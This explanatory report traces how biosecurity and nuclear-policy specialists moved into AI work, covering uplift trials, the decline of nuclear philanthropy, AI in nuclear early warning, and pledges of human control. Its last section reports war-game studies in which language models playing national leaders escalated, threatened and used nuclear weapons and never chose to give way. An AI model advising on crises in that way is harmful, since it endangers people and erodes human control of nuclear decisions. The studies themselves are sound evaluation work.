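# Redirecting biosecurity and nuclear expertise toward AI

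## The two fields and what it means to redirect them

Since about 2021, specialists in preventing pandemics, biological weapons and nuclear war have shifted part of their work to where their fields overlap with artificial intelligence (AI). Biosecurity groups test whether AI models could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen, and design safeguards for those models. Nuclear experts study AI in the systems that warn of a missile attack, and some apply ideas from the Cold War to the competition over AI. Both fields were already busy with other problems that still remain, so the value of this shift depends a good deal on what these specialists were already doing.

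### Biosecurity

Disease outbreaks begin when a pathogen passes from animals to people, escapes from a laboratory by accident, or is released on purpose. WHO's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022) distinguishes biosafety, the containment practices that prevent unintentional exposure or release, from biosecurity, the measures against theft, misuse and intentional release. Many people who call themselves biosecurity specialists use the term more loosely, for protection against any outbreak that could become a catastrophe, and this report does the same.

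Grouping the causes together is practical because doctors treating the first patients often cannot tell which cause is responsible. WHO's *Deliberate events* (2024) points out that a deliberate release may be covert, and WHO advises countries to use one system to prepare for natural, accidental and deliberate events.

The work divides roughly into prevention, detection and response. Governments use more categories. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, lists detection, prevention, preparedness, response and recovery as the goals of the national biodefense strategy. Prevention includes the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or using biological weapons. It also includes laboratory rules and the oversight of dual-use research, meaning legitimate science that others could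 use to cause harm. Detection means noticing an outbreak early, from hospital reports, genetic sequencing or samples of air and sewage. The US BioWatch program, which samples city air for signs of an attack, has had trouble with false alarms set off by harmless natural microbes. Response covers vaccines, drugs, protective equipment, hospital capacity and forensic work to find out where a pathogen came from.

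Specialists divide a deliberate biological attack into stages, in which the attacker forms the intent, acquires the knowledge, obtains materials, produces the agent and releases it. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates planning from physical execution because a plan alone cannot infect anyone. Different safeguards apply at different stages. A good record of tracing attacks to the perpetrators may discourage people from forming the intent. Restrictions on AI models can limit access to knowledge. Synthesis screening, in which suppliers of synthetic DNA or RNA check orders and customers for warning signs, can make dangerous materials harder to obtain. Ordering DNA is a physical chokepoint, a material step that an attacker must complete and where others can intervene.

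People with plenty of knowledge have failed at the later stages. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, had a virologist with a doctorate leading its biological program and still failed to produce a working weapon. The Soviet and Iraqi state programs had far more people but struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. One of the main disagreements in the debate about AI and biology is how much the knowledge stage still holds attackers back, compared with the stages after it.

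### Nuclear policy

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nuclear specialists therefore reason from a short history of crises, what they can learn about arsenals, and theory. The central idea is deterrence, in which a state refrains from attacking because it expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh any gain from the attack. The threat of retaliation works only if the potential attacker believes that the other state can and would carry it out.

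Suppose one state could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. The rival could not credibly threaten to retaliate, and in a crisis its leaders would have a reason to fire first, while they still could. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, removes that pressure. States pursue it by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. A technology that finds hidden weapons can therefore make war more likely, even though it sounds defensive.

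Arms control consists of agreements between rivals to limit their weapons or how they deploy them, usually with some way to check compliance. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for instance, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each side sent inspectors to verify that the other had complied.

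Nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or to terrorists. It rests mainly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and on international inspectors who check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to bombs. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are both difficult to make, so inspectors can keep count of the material. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for because pathogens multiply and much of the equipment has ordinary uses, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. This difference matters when people propose nuclear-style agreements for AI and have to say what an inspector would look at.

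The last concept is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a piece for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) explains that US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to track possible launches but rely on human operators to judge whether a threat is real. Technical faults have caused several false alarms. This explains the interest in keeping a human in the loop, a rule that a person must take part in specified decisions, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI in these warning systems was an obvious first topic for nuclear experts.

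### Language models and biological design tools

Biosecurity specialists worry about two kinds of AI. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term "biological design tools" and a distinction between the two kinds of risk that much of the later literature has kept. Language models mainly widen access, because they can bring existing knowledge to people who lack training, while design tools mainly increase the maximum possible harm, because they could let skilled people make something worse than anything now available. Sandbrink was most worried about the combination, since it could enable more people to cause that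 greater harm.

Sandbrink also asked which parts of laboratory skill a language model could supply. Some are manual, such as the feel for using a pipette, and a chatbot does little to teach them. A model might well provide knowledge that is spread across several specialties, or the small adjustments that scientists seldom write down but could explain if asked.

The distinction has since become less clear. In *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis judged that novices were unlikely to succeed with the design tools available in autumn 2023, because these required both scientific and programming expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI agents can operate specialized biological tools for a user through a chat interface, but it found little research on how much this helps beginners. By then, researchers had also used a biological model to generate from scratch a significantly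 modified virus that infects bacteria, not people.

Safeguards still differ greatly between language models and biological design tools. Fairly few companies build the leading language models, and those that keep a model on their own servers can filter its answers or offer managed access, in which only vetted users get the sensitive capabilities. Many biological design tools come from academic groups that publish them openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. A biosecurity expert who wants to help with language models can work with a handful of firms, but there is often no firm behind a design tool.

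### Uplift

Much of the new biological work tries to measure one quantity. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet and other ordinary resources alone. The comparison carries all the weight. A model can explain a procedure flawlessly and give no uplift, if its user would have found an equally good explanation in a textbook. In the simplest kind of trial, the result is a difference between two success rates:

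uplift = (success rate with AI) − (success rate with the internet only)

Suppose 10 of 50 volunteers using a model complete a task, and 5 of 50 without one do. The uplift is 20% − 10%, or 10 percentage points. Someone could also truthfully report that the model doubled the success rate, but groups of this size produce such a gap by chance fairly often.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. This result measures the model's own ability and doesn't show what a beginner could do in a laboratory with its advice.

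*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show. The difference above can be zero or negative. Safety researchers also tend to use the word for a gain that creates or amplifies risk, while people who study work performance use it for any gain.

The tasks pose a harder problem. Researchers who tested real weapons work could break national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A trial therefore measures uplift on a substitute task, usually for one or two stages of the path, and someone has to judge what the result implies for the whole path. The trials of 2025 and 2026 have narrowed this gap but not closed it.

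### Four meanings of redirection

Core work is biosecurity or nuclear work that would be worth doing even if AI did not exist, such as outbreak detection or arms control between nuclear states. Intersection work deals with areas where biological or nuclear risks overlap with AI. People use "redirection" for at least four different changes, so the word can mean more than a simple transfer from core work to intersection work.

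An organization may take up a new subject. The Global Risk Program of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington, deals with nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and asteroid impacts. In June 2025 the federation and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gathered more than 50 experts to discuss AI and biology. The federation published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), with money from the institute. Such work gives AI policy knowledge it lacks. One participant noted that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and tested models from 2022, the kind of delay that more expert hours could help shorten. But unless new money pays for new staff, analysts who work on AI will have less time for laboratories or arsenals.

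Adopting a new method changes a field's tools but not its purpose. The US Defense Department's chemical and biological defense program and its Defense Innovation Unit, for example, have announced a project to use AI in biosurveillance. This is still core biosecurity work, and biosecurity benefits directly if it succeeds. The likely drawbacks are the system's price and the chance that it performs badly, since false alarms can quickly erode trust, as BioWatch showed.

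Existing work can also be relabelled as a response to AI. DNA suppliers were already screening orders voluntarily when President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. Batalis explains that the order required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that attest to screening, but did not compel suppliers to screen. Since screening would be useful even without chatbots, this can fairly be read as AI framing, which means presenting biosecurity or nuclear work as a response to AI in order to win money or political attention. The accompanying framework also expanded the kinds of dangerous sequence that suppliers were asked to check for, so the change was more than a label. Such a label takes little away from core work at first and may bring it support that it could not get under its own name. But work that comes to depend on the label is at risk if AI policy changes.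 President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025, for reasons that had little to do with DNA.

Finally, people change jobs. A virologist might leave an outbreak-detection laboratory for an AI company, where she writes biological test questions and reviews safeguards. The company gets judgement that it could not have got from published papers, but the laboratory loses all of her time, and she may not come back. The loss is small if the laboratory can hire someone nearly as good, but it could be large if she was one of a few people who could do the work. Her value to the company likewise depends on who would otherwise have filled the post. Advocates and critics of such moves argued over this in 2025.

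These differences make raw counts of "AI and biosecurity" projects hard to interpret. If half of a funder's biosecurity grants mention AI, the funder may have given up half of its core work or none of it. Batalis warned early on that focusing only on AI could draw effort away from existing gaps in biosecurity. This warning applies most to new subjects and changed jobs, and much less to new methods. A new label might even help fill some of those gaps.

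So the first question about any particular move is which of these changes took place. The larger questions are what biosecurity and nuclear experts contributed to the handling of AI that others could not have, what they stopped doing and whether anyone took it over, and which grants, employers and political openings brought the move about.

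## The funding of both fields before the turn to AI

When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, nuclear policy groups had been losing private donors for almost forty years, and public funding for biosecurity was falling after the largest surge in its history. These trends had little to do with AI, but they affected which experts were looking for new work and who could pay them.

### The decline of nuclear philanthropy

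Governments pay for nuclear weapons and for inspectors, but much of the independent research and advocacy on avoiding nuclear war depends on foundations. In 1984, 75 foundations made grants in international security. The number fell to 55 by 1988 and 25 by 1994. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025), an essay for the Open Nuclear Network, takes these figures from Mitchel Wallerstein, who gave them in 2001 when he was a vice president of the MacArthur Foundation. The figures are counts of donors, not dollars, so they may overstate the loss of funding if the small donors left first.

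The end of the Cold War explains part of the drop, though twenty foundations had already left before the Berlin Wall fell. Persbo and Seyle list other reasons: some funders thought arms control had stalled, others turned to terrorism and civil wars, and even the successes were hard to credit to private grants. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations withdrew in the 2000s. Many groups then turned to governments, but government funding shrank too.

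The MacArthur Foundation stayed in the nuclear field, and in 2015 it made nuclear weapons one of its "Big Bets", time-limited programs that were each meant to bring about a large change. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, it gave $100 million between 2015 and 2020, after $460 million over the previous three decades. The goal was to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons and to eliminate the stockpiles.

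The consulting firm ORS Impact evaluated MacArthur's program in 2020. It credited the grantees with useful policy ideas and with keeping diplomatic channels open, but saw no "line-of-sight" to a stable nuclear regime by 2025 or a negotiated agreement on weapons material by 2030. In February 2021, MacArthur told its grantees that it would leave the field after a final $30 million program from 2021 to 2023.

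In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the Arms Control Association was puzzled by MacArthur's decision to leave the nuclear field. It asked why the foundation, if it could not reach one nuclear goal, did not choose another that it could reach. The association had an obvious interest in the answer, since MacArthur provided $400,000 of its $1.6 million annual budget, but the objection is a good one. ORS Impact's finding is a reason to drop that goal, but it doesn't by itself explain leaving the field.

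The rest of the explanation is probably how MacArthur was run. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding* describes all four Big Bets as temporary by design, including the much larger ones on climate and criminal justice. The president who started them left in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who led the nuclear program, moved to the Ploughshares Fund in 2020. Their departures left few senior people at the foundation to argue for a new nuclear strategy.

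### How much nuclear money was left

MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45% of the philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, most of them American. Other estimates of its share vary widely. Alexandra Toma, then executive director of the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors, put it at 32%, or about $15 million of $47 million a year, in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022). *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (2022), which she and a colleague wrote for The Chronicle of Philanthropy a few months later, said that nearly 60% of the previous year's nuclear funds had come from MacArthur.

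The yearly totals, which help to reconcile these numbers, come from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database that Toma's network runs with Candid, an organization that collects data on foundations. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a 2022 forecasting question, lists the map's totals for 2016 to 2021. Figures published closer to the time are available for a few years in the Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2016), Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019), and Longley's article *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders* (2020).

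| Year of grants | Map total as listed in 2022 | Index figure published earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | $29.8 million |
| 2016 | $45.9 million | – |
| 2017 | $72.9 million | $48.1 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million | $37 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million | – |
| 2020 | $33.5 million | – |
| 2021 | $27.2 million | – |

The two columns differ widely for 2017 and 2018. One possible cause is that foundations can add old grants to the database after an index has appeared. If so, the totals for 2020 and 2021 were probably still incomplete in 2022, and the apparent fall of two thirds since 2018 is too steep. The data are better evidence that funding fell than of how much it fell.

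If MacArthur gave its average of $15 million every year, its share of the map's total would have been 18% in 2018, 45% in 2020 and 55% in 2021. So the three estimates of its importance may all be roughly right for different years.

Only rough estimates exist for the years after 2021. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that annual funding fell from $50 million to $30 million because of MacArthur's exit. The Carnegie Corporation of New York wrote in *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) that support had dwindled, but gave no total.

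Toma had expected a smaller gap. MacArthur's final program would pay out about $10 million a year until 2023, and Longview Philanthropy, a newer grantmaker, planned to give another $10 million a year. Together these would at first more than cover MacArthur's usual $15 million a year. After the final program ended, Longview's grants alone would leave the field with about $42 million a year instead of $47 million.

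Toma did not think filling this gap would be enough. The US government spends about $63 billion a year on its nuclear forces, and she wanted private money to pay for a check on them. She also predicted with "very high confidence" that the field would suffer a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. She was writing to attract new donors, which is a reason to treat that prediction with some care.

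The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on 62 interviews with 68 people, conducted between December 2022 and July 2024. Grantees gave 32 of the interviews. The largest part of the final program, $12.8 million, went to ten established organizations as flexible support so that they could look for other donors. Nearly half of them found some replacement money. Most still doubted they could continue their work as before, and a couple thought their organization or the whole field was in crisis.

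The evaluators did not count how many experts had left, so Toma's prediction remains untested. A few grantees observed that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. The field's leaders had stayed the same for decades. If this pattern was general, the cuts fell hardest on newcomers, who have the most time to learn another subject and the least reason to wait for the field to recover.

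### Biosecurity: panic and neglect

Biosecurity had far more money than the nuclear field, but most of it was public and came after emergencies. The foundations that paid for nuclear work had funded little work on biosecurity. For 2013, the Foundation Center's index listed three grants on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, worth a total of $0.2 million, compared with 125 grants on nuclear issues.

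Congress was the main funder in the United States. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it set aside $5.6 billion over ten years through Project BioShield to buy vaccines and drugs against biological and other unconventional attacks. The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity, paid for epidemic work as part of global health. In 2017 they helped several governments launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

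Work on deliberate attacks and worst-case pandemics had fewer private donors. The most important was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the leading research groups. Other foundations supported single projects. A Rockefeller Foundation grant record, *Nuclear Threat Initiative*, shows that the organization of that name received about $1.25 million for the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which compares how well countries are prepared for outbreaks. The organization works on biological as well as nuclear threats. It was also one of MacArthur's largest nuclear grantees, so it could lose donors in one field while raising money in the other.

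Pandemic specialists describe public funding as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends. In December 2014, for example, Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money to fight the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In April 2016, with Ebola fading and Congress slow to fund the response to the Zika virus, the White House moved about half a billion dollars of the Ebola money to Zika.

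COVID-19 brought a much larger surge in funding. In 2020 the US government committed more than $10 billion to developing and buying vaccines. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never funded the plan at close to that scale. In March 2022, while the virus was still circulating, congressional leaders dropped about $15 billion for the COVID response from a spending bill.

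Some of this decline was reasonable, because a country needs fewer emergency purchases once most people are vaccinated. But core work such as outbreak detection has to continue between emergencies. A laboratory that buys sequencing machines with an emergency grant cannot easily keep the people who run them when the grant ends.

Persbo and Seyle see a similar tendency in nuclear policy, with alarm at the start of the war in Ukraine and long neglect otherwise. But nuclear philanthropy had no surge comparable to that of 2020, and MacArthur still withdrew from the field after the invasion of February 2022.

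### The collapse of FTX

For most of 2022, it looked as though one new donor might offset some of these losses. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed the Future Fund, which launched that February and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year. Pandemics and AI were among its main subjects. His brother ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied Congress for preparedness funding. Toma's paper, published in June, praised Bankman-Fried for seeing that donors needed political power.

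FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many promised grants. Recipients who had already been paid worried that a bankruptcy court could demand the money back.

In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors published by the charity Founders Pledge, Ruhl (2023) concluded that the Future Fund's collapse had probably shrunk the pool of possible nuclear money significantly, though he called the exact effect uncertain. One of the fund's largest grants had been intended partly for nuclear grantmaking, and the fund had named great-power conflict as a subject for later grants. Ruhl calculated that without new funders, the field would lose all of MacArthur's $15 million, a 32% reduction. Toma started from the same data but expected $10 million a year from Longview, which left a shortfall of $5 million, or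 about 11%.

The damage to biosecurity is harder to quantify, because much of the lost money was funding that groups expected but had not yet received. The collapse also left privately funded biosecurity work more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which had already chosen pandemics and advanced AI as its two main catastrophic risks. Many biosecurity groups' most important donor was therefore interested in AI years before those groups began testing language models.

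### Whether AI took the money

The evidence suggests that AI did not draw money away from nuclear work before 2023, despite the large gap in funding. The forum post on nuclear funding compares the field's $30 million a year with the hundreds of millions that go to AI safety and to catastrophic biological risks.

Two thirds of the foundations had left by 1994, and the Funding Map's totals peaked in 2018. The review that ended MacArthur's nuclear program took place in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to the foundation's closing evaluation. AI was not among the final program's four themes. The program's new subject was the link between nuclear power and climate change, and the foundation's biggest Big Bet was on climate. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed because of events at the exchange itself.

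Open Philanthropy had little nuclear weapons funding to move to AI, though it is the donor one would most suspect of having done so. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the total size of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants* (havlickova.blanka, 2021), resolved at about $505,000 for nuclear risk. Forecasters had expected about $1.8 million.

The narrower claim that AI drew away potential new donors to nuclear work could still be true. Donors who took up catastrophic risks after 2022 could choose between the two fields, and any who chose AI might otherwise have replaced part of MacArthur's money. Funding totals cannot show this loss because they do not include grants that were never made. Testing the claim would require knowing what those donors would have supported if AI had seemed less urgent.

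A shortage of funding may also have held back the move toward AI at first. Toma expected MacArthur's exit to force the remaining funders to choose between established nuclear work and work on emerging technologies. Carnegie and Open Philanthropy already provided most of the money for the latter. She hoped new donors would take up questions such as how military AI affects nuclear command and control.

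## From 2021: nuclear experts take up AI in command and control

Toma wanted new donors to fund research on how military AI affects nuclear command and control. A small literature on this question already existed by 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) cites studies from 2018 onward. From 2021 the subject moved from research groups into government policy.

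### From the sensor to the launch order

NC3 begins with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that track objects in flight. AI could help distinguish missiles from other objects. Agahi reports that in 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare a heat signature with those of known launches, or detect a faulty sensor. The main weakness is the training data. Nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack, so developers would have to simulate one, and a model trained on simulations may fail on an event that nobody thought to simulate. Horowitz adds that an adversary might hack the software or feed it false signals.

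Officers then combine the sensor readings with other intelligence, a step known as fusion. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would do some of this and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi objects that software may detect a launch correctly and still lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it takes off, and the growing use of AI to predict when a launch is coming. Prediction is riskier still, because an error could lead a state to attack the missiles of a rival that had no plan to fire.

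At the next step, advisers explain the warning and the options to the leader. AI could summarize the evidence faster and compare more options. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much and stop looking for its errors. The standard counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who saw a warning of five American missiles on 26 September 1983 and judged it to be a malfunction. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) recounts that he knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. It had mistaken sunlight for missiles. An officer whose system had been right for years might have believed the warning. Keeping a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. In 2003, US Patriot air-defense batteries with human operators shot down several friendly aircraft.

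The leader then decides. A machine could decide faster, but letting it do so would remove the last person who could doubt the warning.

Finally, the order has to reach the forces. In the United States, a person must activate the Emergency Action Message, and machines then deliver it to commanders automatically, as they did long before machine learning. AI could search the network for weak points. But an attacker who got into the network might try to start a war with a false order, or might block a genuine one, which would weaken the country's second-strike capability.

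### What an alarm means

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why Petrov's doubts were reasonable. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once every 27 years.

chance of attack, given an alarm = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 9%

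In ten million such days there would be 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. So even this very good system would be wrong about ten times out of eleven when it sounded the alarm. The effect of a better sensor depends on what is better about it:

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm means attack |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Detection rises from 99% to 99.9% | 9% |
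| False alarms fall to 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| A second, equally good sensor must agree, and its errors are independent | 99.9% |
| A second sensor must agree, but it repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 49% |
| Same system, but in a crisis where the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

Cutting false alarms greatly raises the chance that an alarm signals a real attack, while catching a few more attacks hardly changes it. This is the best argument for AI at the sensor stage. The two rows on a second sensor show how AI could also undo the gain. If developers train the software for both sensors on the same simulations, both may make the same error, and officers would mistake their agreement for confirmation.

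The last row depends on a political judgement that sensors cannot provide. Petrov also reasoned that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, gives this reason and recounts an earlier American case. In October 1960, a radar station in Greenland warned of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty after its signals bounced off the moon rising over Norway. When a confidence score does not account for how rare attacks are, most warnings can be false even at 99.9%.

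No leader could ignore even a 9% chance of a nuclear attack, so having time to check a warning matters a great deal. A Cold War missile could reach its target in less than 30 minutes. Missiles fired from nearby submarines, or between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, take less, and Orlando thinks newer weapons could cut the time for a decision to three minutes. AI could give leaders some of this time back by processing data faster, if they use it to wait for a second source. But AI could also leave them less time. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, worries in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that AI will speed up operations until people can no longer properly oversee the decisions or the plans behind them.

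### Perimeter and the temptation to automate

The Soviet Union built a partly automated nuclear launch system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, for use if its leaders were dead. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, the system, once activated, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Horowitz writes that most accounts also include rockets that would broadcast the launch order, but that specialists disagree about how the system functioned and whether it was ever fully deployed.

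Perimeter therefore left the last decision to a person. Its purpose was defensive, and it may even have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. But it relied on the assumption that a loss of communication meant the leaders were dead. An accidental explosion together with a communications failure would have looked the same as an attack that killed them.

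Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own Dead Hand because modern weapons leave so little time to respond, but few scholars agree. Horowitz expects the temptation to automate to depend mainly on second-strike capability, because a state that is less confident its weapons would survive an attack is more likely to take dangerous risks with AI. If he is right, anything that threatens a rival's hidden weapons, possibly including AI itself, also gives that rival a reason to automate.

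Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could also help an aggressor. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces with missiles or aircraft. In one version people decide whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the attack. Respondents in both versions learn that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. The citizens each saw one version, while the members of Parliament (MPs) saw both in random order.

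| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | higher | no significant difference, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for defying the threat | lower | lower, but not significantly | 9 points lower |
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons by accident | 13 points higher | higher | no significant difference |

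Participants in the first study were told that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The second study omitted this statement because a real system might allow someone to override the computer, and the effect on support for defying Russia became too uncertain to draw a conclusion from.

Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their own estimates when facing a machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Neither explanation was tested.

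The experiment also assumes that the enemy believes the system exists and is switched on, though convincing an enemy of this would be the hardest part in practice. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a state could bluff, and they describe the effects as meaningful but modest. They argue that even some chance of automation might make an opponent hesitate. That may be so, but respondents would probably have reacted less strongly if they had been told only that the system might be automated.

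### The pledge of human control

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* is an interview with Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former officials who worked on US nuclear policy while the American pledge took shape. McGuire starts with the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Its final report in 2021 recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2021 McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the government declare it would not use AI for such decisions. He remembers the Defense Department's reaction as "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?"

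According to Vaddi, nuclear specialists generally saw AI as a distraction from delayed and expensive weapons programs, China's and Russia's ambitions, and allies who depended on American protection. Most could not see what AI would change. McGuire thinks the pledge got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because the Pentagon had more important things to argue about.

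In the review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted their own versions of this commitment the same year, and the three governments submitted a joint working paper on responsible nuclear practices to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 2022. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi would not call this an agreement, since it was a simpler sentence that appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. He still counts it as a win because China rarely commits itself on nuclear policy.

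AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that Congress has since supported the principle in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. The number of states that have made the pledge depends on what counts as a pledge. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, find that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised human control in some form. The seven include Russia, but Schwartz and Horowitz write that Russia has made no such pledge.

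People sometimes shorten the pledge to "no AI in NC3", which McGuire calls "profoundly wrong". He wants AI throughout the system, especially in early warning, with only the decision to use nuclear weapons reserved for the president. A ban on all AI would also rule out software that reduces false alarms, which could be the most useful kind, judging by the arithmetic above.

McGuire's summary is narrower than the American sentence, which also covers actions critical to *informing* the president. Software that discarded a warning before anyone had seen it, or reported an attack to the president as certain without an officer checking, would arguably break the American promise even if the president gave the order himself. The statement with China covers only the decision, and most of the disputed uses of AI come before it.

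### Language models in simulated crises

Language models could affect nuclear command and control soonest through advice, since defense ministries are already trying them out for analysis and planning. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), an early test, put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

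In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the affected side knew about the change.

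Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of the games. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving way.

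Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight games with a deadline but only one of the six without. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, asked simpler questions far more often. Two scholars of international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country the model advised and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

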